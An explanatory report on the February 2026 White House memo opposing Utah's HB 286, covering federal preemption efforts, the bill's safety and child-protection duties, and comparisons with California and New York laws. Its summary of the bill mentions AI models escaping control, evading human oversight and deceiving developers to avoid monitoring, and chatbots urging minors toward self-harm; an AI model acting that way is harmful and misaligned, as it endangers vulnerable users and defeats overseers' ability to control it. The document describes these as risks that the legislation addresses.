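# The White House memo of February 2026 against Utah's AI transparency bill

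## Background: the federal campaign against state AI laws, and Utah's place in it

On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah legislators a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). The Republican bill would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety and child protection plans. The Utah House never took a final vote on it, and it died when the legislature adjourned on 6 March.

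By then the Trump administration and its allies in Congress had spent most of a year trying to stop states from writing their own rules for AI. They wanted federal law to displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides a conflicting state law, and a regulation can too if an agency issues it under powers Congress gave it. An executive order "does not itself constitute a preempting federal act", as the law firm Mintz wrote in *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. At most, it can direct agencies to look for existing statutes that might support a challenge. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said in December 2025 that an act of Congress could supersede state law but an executive order could not, according to KSL's *Some Utah Republicans push back on Trump's order on AI regulation*.

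A memo has even less force. White House staff cannot make motions in the Utah Legislature, and only Utah's governor can veto its bills. Any effect the memo had came through people who were legally free to ignore it.

### From the Senate vote to the December 2025 order

The administration first hoped Congress would pass a statute. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Senate Republicans then rewrote it so that states wanting federal broadband funds would have to hold off on regulating AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the idea as a way to end "the chaos of 50 different state laws" and stay ahead of foreign adversaries, as KSL reported in *Some Utah GOP lawmakers push back against federal pause on AI laws*.

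On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, adopting an amendment sponsored by Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, opponents of the moratorium outside Congress included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described the result as a loss for Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, two White House technology advisers who had backed the moratorium. By November Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025), but that attempt also failed.

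Trump then acted on his own, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The Federal Register published it as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its opening section objects to state regulation on three grounds: fifty sets of rules make a "patchwork" that start-ups struggle to comply with; some states push developers to build ideological bias into their models (the example is a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination"); and some state laws reach beyond state borders. Trump called for Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome" national standard and told federal agencies to act against the most onerous state laws until it did.

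The order's most direct measure was Section 3, which gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The order suggests suing on the grounds that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations already preempt it. It also allows suits against laws the attorney general judges unlawful on any other ground. In its legal commentary on the order, LawAI interprets this wording as covering whatever basis the department can come up with.

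Section 4 gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a review naming "onerous" state laws and those it thought the task force should challenge. The review had to list laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The second category matters for Utah because HB 286 was mainly a disclosure bill. Being listed would not void a law. Baker Botts, in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, described the review as the first step, followed by referral to the task force; only a court could then strike the law down. Section 6 also targeted disclosure laws by asking the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting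 state standards.

Section 5 again tied broadband money to state AI laws. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program pays for internet networks in places that lack them, and a state may have some of its share left over after covering construction. The order told Commerce to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for these "non-deployment" funds, as far as federal law allows. About $21 billion was at stake nationally, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). Other agencies had to review their discretionary grants and decide whether they could withhold them from states that enacted a conflicting AI law, unless the state agreed not to enforce the law while it received the money.

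That grant provision is the part of the order that comes closest to affecting a bill still in a legislature. The task force can challenge laws, and the Commerce review covers "existing" ones, so neither applied to HB 286 while it was still a bill. Utah legislators could consider what might follow if they passed it, but in February 2026 they had little information. The Justice Department had created its task force on 9 January, and was the only agency to meet its deadline, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, noted in June. The official in charge of the broadband guidance postponed it on 6 March, the day Utah's session ended. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found in late April that the Commerce review and the funding rules were still missing, and described White House calls to state legislators as an ad hoc substitute for a federal policy. In a letter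 of 11 June released by Rep. McClain Delaney's office (2026), members of Congress complained that states still lacked basic guidance on the leftover funds. The order therefore threatened Utah's funding, but when the memo arrived, nobody in Salt Lake City could have known how much money was at risk or on what terms.

### The child safety exception

Section 8 of the order drew particular attention in Utah. Section 8(a) assigns two presidential advisers to write a recommendation to Congress for a law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. Section 8(b) lists subjects on which the recommendation "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws". The list starts with child safety protections, followed by data center infrastructure, states' own purchase and use of AI, and "other topics as shall be determined".

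The exception limits only what the two advisers may ask Congress to do. It does not stop the attorney general from suing over a state child safety law, Commerce from listing one as onerous, or an agency from withholding a grant because of one. The words "otherwise lawful" narrow it further, since the administration could argue that a given law was unlawful on other grounds. Section 8(b) also leaves unclear how to treat a bill that covers several subjects, such as HB 286, which called for both child protection plans and plans for catastrophic risks.

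News reports tended to describe the passage more broadly. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026), for example, called child safety one of the order's exceptions to federal preemption. That is correct for the federal law Trump wanted, but it does not mean the order barred the White House from opposing a state child safety bill. Critics who accused the administration of breaking its own order had a stronger case about the order's spirit than about its text.

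Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was involved in nearly all of this. The order refers to him as the "Special Advisor for AI and Crypto". Agencies had to consult him on the lawsuits, the review of state laws and the grant conditions, and he was one of the two advisers assigned to write the recommendation to Congress. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the article that first made the memo public, he had also criticized California's 2025 transparency law, which HB 286 resembled, for adding to the patchwork.

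### Utah's AI laws and its Republicans' objections

Utah was an unlikely state to clash with a Republican White House. Republicans held the governorship and, according to Ballotpedia's *2026 Utah legislative session*, majorities of 61 to 14 in the House and 23 to 6 in the Senate. They had also been regulating AI for two years with little objection from industry. In 2024 the state passed SB 149, which requires companies to disclose when people are interacting with generative AI. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at that technology. Utah also set up an office for AI policy and a regulatory "sandbox", in which companies test products under state supervision and help officials work out the rules. A 2025 law, SB 271, banned using a person's name or image to endorse products or campaigns without their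 consent. By KSL's count in December 2025, Utah was one of four states with laws regulating AI across the private sector.

While Congress was considering the moratorium, state Rep. Doug Fiefia, a Republican from Herriman who would later sponsor HB 286, wrote a letter asking Utah's two US senators to strip it from the tax bill. Dozens of Utah legislators from both parties signed the letter, including House Speaker Mike Schultz, as FOX 13 News reported in *Utah lawmakers break with Trump, oppose AI moratorium in 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. They argued that a blanket moratorium would undermine state sovereignty and halt work that lawmakers were doing with industry. An executive at SchoolAI, a Utah company that makes chatbots for schools, agreed with them, saying the state's rules had not felt like overreach. Utah's attorney general, Derek Brown, was one of the 40 attorneys general who wrote to Congress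 opposing the measure.

Fiefia is a former Google executive, according to the trade publication PYMNTS, and co-chaired a national task force on state AI policy. When Trump signed the December 2025 order, Fiefia called it "an overreaching act" that disregarded the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. He did not object to a single national framework, but he said Congress should write it, and he complained that the order put state funding at risk without offering a federal standard to replace state law. Gov. Spencer Cox, a Republican and longtime critic of social media companies, responded more mildly. He had announced a "pro-human" AI initiative for Utah the week before, and he asked instead for an order centered on "human flourishing" that would leave states room to protect children.

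Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore, to whom the White House would address its memo two months later, was less worried. He told Cabrera, for *What Utah leaders say about Trump's preemption on AI state regulations* (2025), that he thought Trump had in mind California, Colorado and New York, which wanted to regulate the AI models themselves. Utah, he said, regulated how businesses use AI with consumers, which states have always done. He disliked executive orders that work like legislation, but said the list in section 8(b) "seriously decreases my concerns".

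HB 286 did not fit neatly into Cullimore's distinction. It applied to the companies that train the largest models, so it resembled California's approach more than Utah's earlier laws did. Fiefia said it would not regulate development or micromanage algorithms, and would only require companies to explain how they planned to keep people safe. Cabrera's later article, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026), reports that Republican leaders were unwilling to regulate the technology's development because they feared companies would leave the country for laxer laws. A Utah Republican could therefore have protested against federal preemption in 2025 and still had doubts about this bill in 2026, regardless of the memo. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, also a Republican, would have managed it there if the House had passed it.

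### How a House bill moves in Utah

The Utah Legislature meets for 45 days a year, and in 2026 the session ran from 20 January to 6 March. A new House bill goes to the Rules Committee, which picks a standing committee to hear it. The standing committee holds a public meeting, usually takes comments, and can amend the bill, hold it, table it or send it on, according to an outline by the Utah Office of Legislative Research and General Counsel (2014). If the House adopts a favorable committee report, the bill goes onto the third reading calendar, the list of bills awaiting debate and a final vote. It needs 38 votes from the 75 members to pass, however many attend. It then goes through the same process in the Senate.

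A bill can wait on that calendar without coming to a vote. Under the Utah Legislature's *Title HR4. House Floor Procedures*, a majority may "circle" a bill, which holds it in its place on the calendar. Sponsors themselves may want this while they count votes or negotiate an amendment. Only the chief House sponsor can move to lift the circle on a House bill, and that motion also needs a majority. If colleagues do not want to vote on the bill, the sponsor's motion can fail, or the sponsor may expect it to fail and never make it.

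The House may not consider its own members' bills after day 42, apart from appropriations, unless 50 members vote to suspend the rule. In 2026 day 42 fell on 3 March, according to the Utah Legislature's *House Schedule* (2026). The House can also send a bill from the calendar back to the Rules Committee. Earlier in the session a simple majority of those present can usually recall it, but on the last three days that takes two thirds.

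The last entry in a failed bill's history is often "strike enacting clause". The enacting clause is the wording at the head of a bill that declares the legislature is making law, and the bill has no legal effect without it. During a session, 38 House members can kill a bill by voting to strike the clause. The House cannot then revive that bill, but any representative can introduce an identical one.

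## What HB 286 would have required

Under HB 286, the largest AI developers would have had to follow the safety and child protection plans they published and report to the state when something went wrong. Each company would have chosen its own precautions. On 27 January 2026, a committee of the Utah House of Representatives (2026) recommended the first substitute, a revised text that replaced the original bill. That text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have added an "AI Transparency Act" to the state code as sections 13-72b-101 to 13-72b-204 (here sections 101 to 204), effective 6 May 2026.

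The bill was inspired by Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after talking to OpenAI's ChatGPT about his mental health, KUER reported. *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans* (Cabrera, 2026) describes the committee hearing where Fiefia told Raine's story. He called the death preventable and said OpenAI, trying to keep up with a competitor, had rushed out the version Raine used. Raine's family is suing the company, and their lawsuit is one of 13 that a San Francisco judge coordinated in January, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The litigation was still at an early stage in August, when a judge approved the team of lawyers leading it, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

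Secure AI Project, a San Francisco advocacy group, helped shape the bill, according to TechBuzz News (2026). When committee members asked at the hearing whether the bill went too far, Fiefia answered that he had already removed a mandatory third-party audit and the creation of standards for safety protocols.

### Who and what the bill covered

HB 286 defined a "frontier developer" as a company that had used at least 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train a model, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Most of the bill's duties would have applied only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. Accredited universities would have been exempt when they built or used frontier models purely for academic research.

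The child protection duties would have applied to large frontier developers that operated a "covered chatbot", meaning a service that holds humanlike conversations, has at least one million monthly active users, and is foreseeably likely to attract minors. A firm that built a popular companion chatbot on another company's model would not have needed a child protection plan, and the supplier's plan would not have had to cover that chatbot. A large developer's own chatbot would have been covered even if it did not run on a frontier model, so the developer could not have avoided the duties by using a smaller, cheaper one.

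Section 101 defines the two "covered risks". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. The harm also has to come about in one of these ways:

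- The model helps someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of programs if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm.

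A child safety risk is a material and foreseeable risk that the chatbot will behave toward a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. The definition expressly includes injury through self-harm. A "child safety incident" is an occurrence of such behavior, but its definition doesn't mention self-harm. A developer's lawyers might have argued that self-harm was therefore excluded, although a court could easily have read "death or bodily injury" to include it.

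### The plans

Section 102 requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a "public safety plan" for catastrophic risks. The plan must describe in detail how the company handles ten matters. Several concern testing: what level of capability the company treats as dangerous, how it checks whether a model has reached that level, how it acts on the results, and how it uses outside evaluators. Others concern management, such as how the company draws on national and international standards, responds to incidents, makes sure its staff follow the plan, and decides when to update it.

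Two of the ten requirements for the plan would have applied before the public had access to a model. The company would have had to explain how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it) from theft or tampering, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Fiefia's assurance that the bill would not regulate development was accurate in that no provision limited what a company could build or required state approval, but the plan would have covered some of a company's internal activity before release.

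The child protection plan in section 103 follows the same pattern and covers seven topics. The company has to describe how it assesses risks to minors, reduces those risks, uses outside evaluators, identifies and responds to incidents, applies standards, updates the plan, and enforces it internally. The bill does not require age checks or parental controls, or ban any kind of conversation.

Many developers already published safety policies, but they could abandon them at will. HB 286 would have required developers to "comply with" both plans, so breaking a published plan would have violated state law. The weakness is that each company would have written its own plan and could have rewritten it. After a material change, the company would have had 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, but no provision stopped it from lowering its standards. A vague plan might have failed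 the requirement to describe things "in detail", but the bill set no minimum level of safety, so the attorney general would have had no standard for judging a clear and detailed plan that was poor.

### Summaries, statements and incident reports

Section 104 would have required a large frontier developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model. The summaries had to include the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps the company took under its plan. The same requirement would have applied to child safety assessments before a new or substantially modified model went into a covered chatbot. This provision comes closest to addressing Fiefia's complaint about a rushed release. A company in a hurry would have had to show what testing it had done, though it could still have released the model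 after a short or unfavorable assessment.

Section 105 would have banned materially false or misleading statements about covered risks and how a company manages them, as well as misleading omissions. The ban would have applied to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. It would also have barred large frontier developers from misleading the public about whether they were following their plans. Statements made in good faith would have been exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

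Section 106 deals with reports to the state. A large frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a safety incident to report it to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The duty covers child safety incidents and "critical safety incidents", which include:

- theft, tampering or accidental release of a frontier model's weights;
- harm on the scale of a catastrophic loss;
- loss of control over a frontier model, if it injures or kills someone or shows a materially increased catastrophic risk;
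- a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows such an increased risk.

When a critical safety incident put people in immediate danger of death or serious injury, the developer would have had to tell a law enforcement or public safety agency within 24 hours. Child safety incidents were a separate category, so the 24-hour deadline did not apply to them as such. An incident in which a chatbot pushed a child toward self-harm would ordinarily have fallen under the 15-day rule, even though the bill grew out of a teenager's suicide. Cabrera summarized the reporting duty as covering incidents that affect Utah children, but the bill's text does not limit it to children in Utah.

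The developer would also have had to send the office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. These summaries would have been due at least every three months, unless the office agreed to a different schedule. The office could have passed both kinds of report to the governor, legislators, other state agencies or the federal government. From November 2027, it would have given a legislative committee an annual report with anonymized information about what it had received and recommendations for changing the law.

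### Limits on disclosure

The bill would have let companies redact parts of published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Companies would have had to describe what they had removed and why, as far as they could without defeating the purpose of the redactions, and keep the full version for five years. The office could also have treated incident reports and internal-use reports as protected records if they met conditions in the state's public records law.

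Section 106 would have allowed, but not required, the office to create "alternate compliance procedures" if the federal government set reporting requirements at least as strict as Utah's. The office could then have spared companies from reporting the same incident under two sets of rules, but companies would still have had to publish their plans. A severability clause in section 109 would have kept the rest of the act in force if a court struck down one part, so the child protection plan requirement could have survived a successful challenge to the public safety plan requirement.

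### Penalties, whistleblowers and cost

Large frontier developers that broke these rules would have faced civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The attorney general would have had to sue for the money on behalf of the office. Smaller frontier developers would have had to obey the ban on false statements, but section 107 provided no penalty for them. The bill did not give injured families a new right to sue, and it left their rights under other laws intact.

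The bill gives employees a right to sue over retaliation. Sections 201 to 204 protect anyone who works for wages for a frontier developer and reports to the office, in writing and with a reasonable belief, a violation of the act or a specific and substantial threat to public safety or to a minor. Complaints through the company's internal process are also protected. Large developers have to let employees complain anonymously, give them monthly updates, and share the complaints every quarter with officers and directors, except any who are accused. Employees who sue can seek reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs. The bill does not protect employees who knowingly or recklessly make false reports, and a court can order them to pay the company's legal fees.

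Legislative analysts estimated the cost to the state twice. For the original bill, the Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 286* (2026) put spending by the Department of Commerce at $54,800 to start and $208,000 a year after that, and assumed no income from penalties. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note 1st Sub. H.B. 286 (Buff)* (2026) kept the start-up cost but raised the annual cost to $227,700, with $105,000 for the department and $122,700 for the attorney general's lawsuits. It also assumed one first violation a year, with the maximum penalty of $1 million paid in full into a new enforcement account. Under that assumption, the substitute would have brought in $772,300 a year more than it cost. Without the penalty, the annual cost would still have been small for a state budget. The analysts also expected a "medium" increase in the regulatory burden on Utah residents or businesses.

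### A worked example

Suppose a company had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, had $600 million in revenue the previous year, and ran a chatbot with two million monthly users, many of them teenagers. It would have passed all of HB 286's thresholds, so it would have had to publish a public safety plan and a child protection plan, along with summaries of its assessments for any new model it released after the act took effect.

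On 1 September 2026 Alder learns that its chatbot urged a 15-year-old to hurt himself and that he was injured. This is a child safety incident, so Alder has until 16 September to report it to the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. It has to call the police within 24 hours only if the event is also a critical safety incident. That could happen if the injury resulted from a "loss of control" of a frontier model, a phrase the bill does not define, and the danger was still imminent. Alder also has to follow its own child protection plan. If it then makes a material change to the plan, it has 30 days to publish the new version. If it substantially modifies the model behind the chatbot, it has to publish a summary of the new child safety assessment before putting the model into service.

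Alder would not face a penalty for the incident itself, but if it failed to report the incident, the attorney general could sue for up to $1 million. A second unreported incident could cost up to $3 million more, for a total of $4 million, or about 0.7% of Alder's annual revenue. The bill has no rule for counting violations. The attorney general might argue that failing to report an incident and failing to follow the plan were two separate violations, in which case a single episode could cost the full $4 million.

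If Alder's revenue had been $400 million instead, the bill would not have required it to publish plans or report the incident. The bill would still have prohibited it from making misleading statements or retaliating against whistleblowers.

### Comparison with California and New York

Fiefia told the committee that the child protection plan was the part other states did not require. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained more broadly that the bill went well beyond the laws of California and New York. The bill and those two laws share long passages almost word for word, including most of the definition of catastrophic risk and the ten topics of the safety plan.

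California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025; AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. Gov. Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, then signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended wording was already public, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), when the White House sent its memo to Utah. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

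| | HB 286 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for catastrophic risks | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Yearly review of that plan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Child protection plan | Yes, for covered chatbots | No | No |
| Basic report on each new frontier model | No | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Who reports incidents | Large frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
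| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline for imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Only if it leads to death or injury | Only if it leads to death or injury |
| Summaries of internal-use risks | Every three months, unless the state agrees otherwise | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, unless the state agrees otherwise |
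| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower protection | All employees | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | None in the act |
| Registration and fees | No | No | Yes |

*Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, in the newsletter Model Republic, identified child safety as the main area in which HB 286 went beyond California's SB 53, and the texts of the two measures support this. Neither SB 53 nor New York's law would have required Alder to report what its chatbot did to the 15-year-old, because both are about large-scale catastrophes and loss of control.

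HB 286 also went further than SB 53 and the RAISE Act in smaller ways. Those laws count help with a weapon only if it is "expert-level", while HB 286 counted any assistance that materially contributed to a catastrophic loss. HB 286 also treated a loss of control as reportable before anyone was hurt, if the event showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, whereas the California and New York laws require death or injury first. It required companies to publish their risk summaries before releasing a model, while the other two let them do so at the same time.

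In other respects, HB 286 would have required less than the California and New York laws. Those states require every frontier developer, including those below the revenue threshold, to report critical safety incidents and to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. HB 286 would have exempted smaller developers from both requirements. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement every two years that identifies their main owners, and to pay a share of the cost of running the system. Under HB 286, large developers would have paid only if they broke the law.

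HB 286's whistleblower protections would have been stronger than California's in some ways and weaker in others, a more mixed comparison than Model Republic's description of the bill as "broader" suggests. Utah would have protected all of a developer's employees and offered double back pay, but an employee would have had to prove that the company retaliated because of the report. California protects far fewer people, but their cases are easier to win because once an employee shows that the report contributed to the company's action, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway.

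All three texts address federal rules on incident reporting. California lets its Office of Emergency Services designate a federal standard, which a developer can then choose to follow instead of the state's reporting rules. New York has a similar procedure but still requires copies of the reports. HB 286 would have let Utah's office set up something comparable but left out the details, so companies would not have known how it worked until the office wrote the rules.

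## How the pressure was applied: the memo and the private conversations

The White House objected to HB 286 in a memo to Utah's legislative leaders and in private conversations with Fiefia. The memo is public, but most of what is known about officials' requests in the conversations comes from one unnamed source.

### The memo

The document, headed "MEMO", is a few lines long. It lists a sender, a subject ("Opposition to Utah HB 286") and a date (12 February 2026), followed by a single sentence. The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs says there that it is "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and calls it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda".

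The published copy of the memo has no "To" line and no signature, so it does not show which official wrote or approved the text. It cites no law. The December 2025 order had suggested several legal grounds for attacking state AI laws, but the office used none of them and did not mention the order or its child safety exception. The office also did not specify whether it objected to the bill's catastrophic risk plans, child protection plans, incident reports, whistleblower rules or all of them. It proposed no amendment and did not say what would happen if Utah passed the bill.

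The phrase "AI Agenda" is the closest thing to a reason, but the office did not define it. It could refer to the December 2025 order, the AI Action Plan the administration released in the summer of 2025, or a general preference for leaving AI companies alone. Anyone who wanted to bring the bill into line with the agenda would have had to guess which one was meant.

### Date, recipient and first publication

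The White House sent the memo on Thursday, 12 February, according to Deseret News (2026), which saw a copy. Axios obtained it and published the first story on Sunday, 15 February. Some later accounts confuse the two dates. Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update*, for instance, gives the 15th as the date the memo was sent. PYMNTS's *Utah Becomes Site of Last Flashpoint Between States and the White House* (2026) gives the correct date and, like Deseret News, credits Axios with discovering the memo.

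Accounts differ on who received the memo. Axios called it a letter to Cullimore, the Senate majority leader, and Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) still named him as the recipient in late November. Deseret News wrote that it went to "leaders at the Utah Legislature". AP's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) names the Senate as the recipient, and NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* names Fiefia. These accounts could all be true if the White House sent the same page to several people, or if Cullimore passed it on. Cullimore is the best-supported answer, because Axios had the document first and named a specific recipient. His office did not respond to Axios' questions.

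He was a slightly odd choice, since HB 286 was still in the House and he had no formal role in it. But he led the majority in the Senate, which would have received the bill next, and according to Deseret News he had sponsored most of Utah's earlier AI laws. He also preferred to regulate only the uses of AI, which put him closer to the administration than Fiefia was.

Mintz suggested that the memo could serve as a signal to other states considering AI safety bills, and it may well have done so. However, legislators elsewhere learned of it because Axios obtained a copy, and the White House did not answer Axios' requests for comment. If the aim was to warn other states, sending a one-page memo to Utah's leaders was an unreliable method.

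### The conversations with Fiefia

According to Axios, White House officials had several conversations with Fiefia in the two weeks before its story and urged him not to move the bill forward. They offered no specific changes that would have made it acceptable. One official reportedly said there was "nothing Fiefia can do" to make him happy.

Counting back from 15 February, the conversations Axios described began around the start of the month, a few days after the House committee approved the bill on 27 January. KUER reported that the bill had been stalled in the House since the beginning of February. The memo therefore came after about two weeks of private talks, and it put in writing roughly what the official had reportedly already told Fiefia. The memo's "unfixable" closely matches the source's "nothing Fiefia can do", which gives the source's account some support, though a source who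 had seen the memo could have echoed it.

The sourcing is thin. Axios cited "sources" for its general claim that the White House was pressing Fiefia to abandon the bill, but only one source for the details: the number of conversations, the lack of proposed changes and the official's remark. Axios described this source as citing conversations with the White House, which leaves open whether the source was present when officials spoke to Fiefia. Axios named neither the source nor the official, and the source may have had a stake in how the White House came across.

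Later writers often dropped these qualifications. Model Republic presented the conversations as established fact, and wrote that White House officials had told Fiefia something that only one official had reportedly said. In early March, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump about officials "seeking to pressure lawmakers in Utah and other states to abandon legislation", as quoted in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). Their letter shows that many Republicans believed the account, but they wrote it weeks after the story appeared, so it hardly counts as independent confirmation.

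Fiefia has confirmed part of this on the record. He told NPR that the memo was not a "huge shocker" because he had already been hearing the administration's concerns about his bill. He told Deseret News that he had engaged with the White House on "every stage of the bill". If he meant that literally, the first contact came earlier than the two weeks Axios reported. In a statement to Axios, he conceded that he and the White House "did not fully align on the path forward".

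None of those remarks confirms that anyone asked Fiefia to drop the bill. A few days after the memo became public, he told KUER, "I don't see this as a 'Hey, let's shut this down'", and called it a sign of future partnership and dialogue. HB 286 could still have received a vote then, and he had another AI bill in the legislature, so he had good reason not to quarrel with the White House in public. By April, with the session over, he was telling Republican activists in his district that the administration wanted "zero regulations on AI", according to AP. He was then running for the state Senate on AI regulation, and defiance suited him better than it had in February. Both statements were his own interpretation of the administration's position, and neither reveals what officials said to him in private.

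The White House has said little about the talks. An official who spoke to NPR anonymously said the White House had never told a state that it cannot enact child safety protections, but did not address the memo. That statement is compatible with Axios' account, since officials can urge a sponsor to drop a bill without telling the state it has no right to pass one.

Several critics blamed Sacks personally. In a press release from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill*, MacKenzie quoted the group's president, Brad Carson, as saying the memo was more proof that Sacks would "steamroll any law that gets in tech's way". Sacks had a central role in the policy behind the memo. But his name does not appear in the memo, and Axios did not identify him as the official who talked to Fiefia, so his direct involvement in Utah is a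 guess, though a plausible one.

### Whether anyone threatened Utah

There is no public evidence that the administration explicitly threatened Utah over HB 286. The memo mentions no penalty. Axios' source described requests and a refusal to bargain, but no threat to sue the state or withhold money. Broadband Breakfast did not report a threat when it looked back nine months later, and neither did NPR or AP after interviewing Fiefia, who by then had less reason to be discreet. A threat made by phone could have stayed private. The White House stated its opposition in writing and reportedly asked the sponsor to give up the bill, but claims about what Utah's leaders feared are inference.

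The December 2025 order had given state leaders reason to fear lawsuits and the loss of broadband money. Deseret News wrote that they "seemed wary" of defending the bill because of possible legal action, but this was the newspaper's interpretation, and it quoted none of them on the risk of a lawsuit. The leaders it interviewed talked about national security, the patchwork of state laws and the merits of regulating uses of AI instead of models. Even if HB 286 had become law, Axios expected the administration to go after California's and New York's laws first.

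In Virginia, Democrats tabled or killed more than a dozen AI bills partly because they feared losing federal broadband money, according to Pluribus News' *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure*. The same article attributes the Utah bill's trouble to the administration's opposition and does not mention broadband money there, though Utah legislators may still have worried about losing it without saying so. An analysis in Lawfare argued that the statute behind the broadband program does not clearly let the administration tie the money to a state's AI policy.

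A Republican president can also put pressure on Republican legislators without making threats. In early March, Axios described AI safety bills in several Republican-led states as "chilled by the fear of angering the White House". Such fear is hard to document because legislators who give in to it have little reason to admit it. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group that supported the bill, did not allege a threat but told Axios that the "mid-session attack memo" had caused enough "confusion and conflicting opinions" to doom the bill.

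Justin Haskins of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, thought it made little difference whether the pressure was "explicit or simply implicit". Either way, he wrote in the Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), the effect was to tell Republican states to stand down. He may be right about how legislators react, but the distinction matters more for judging the administration's conduct. Any White House is free to say that it dislikes a state bill, whereas a threat to cut off funds would have raised the question of whether the administration had the power to do so. With no stated consequence, legislators had to estimate for themselves what would happen if they passed the bill, and a cautious one could easily have overestimated the risk.

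### What calling a bill "unfixable" does to a negotiation

When an opponent asks for amendments, the sponsor learns what the objection is and can offer changes to resolve it. Haskins suggested clarifying HB 286's definitions or adjusting its penalties. Fiefia could also have given up the quarterly reports on internal use, raised the revenue threshold, or cut the public safety plan and kept the child protection plan. If the White House had accepted a concession, hesitant House members could have voted for the bill without appearing to defy the president.

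Because the White House called the bill unfixable, Fiefia had no reason to think that amending it would help, and his colleagues had to choose between passing it over the administration's objection and letting it drop. The White House also gave him no argument to answer. If it had said, for example, that a reporting rule violated the First Amendment, he could have asked the legislature's lawyers about it or redrafted the rule. Utah News Dispatch's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (2026) reports that ParentsRISE!, a group that campaigns for online safety and includes parents who have lost children to online harms, made this complaint in a letter to Cox and legislative leaders. The group criticized the White House for offering no specific objections, legal arguments or potential amendments.

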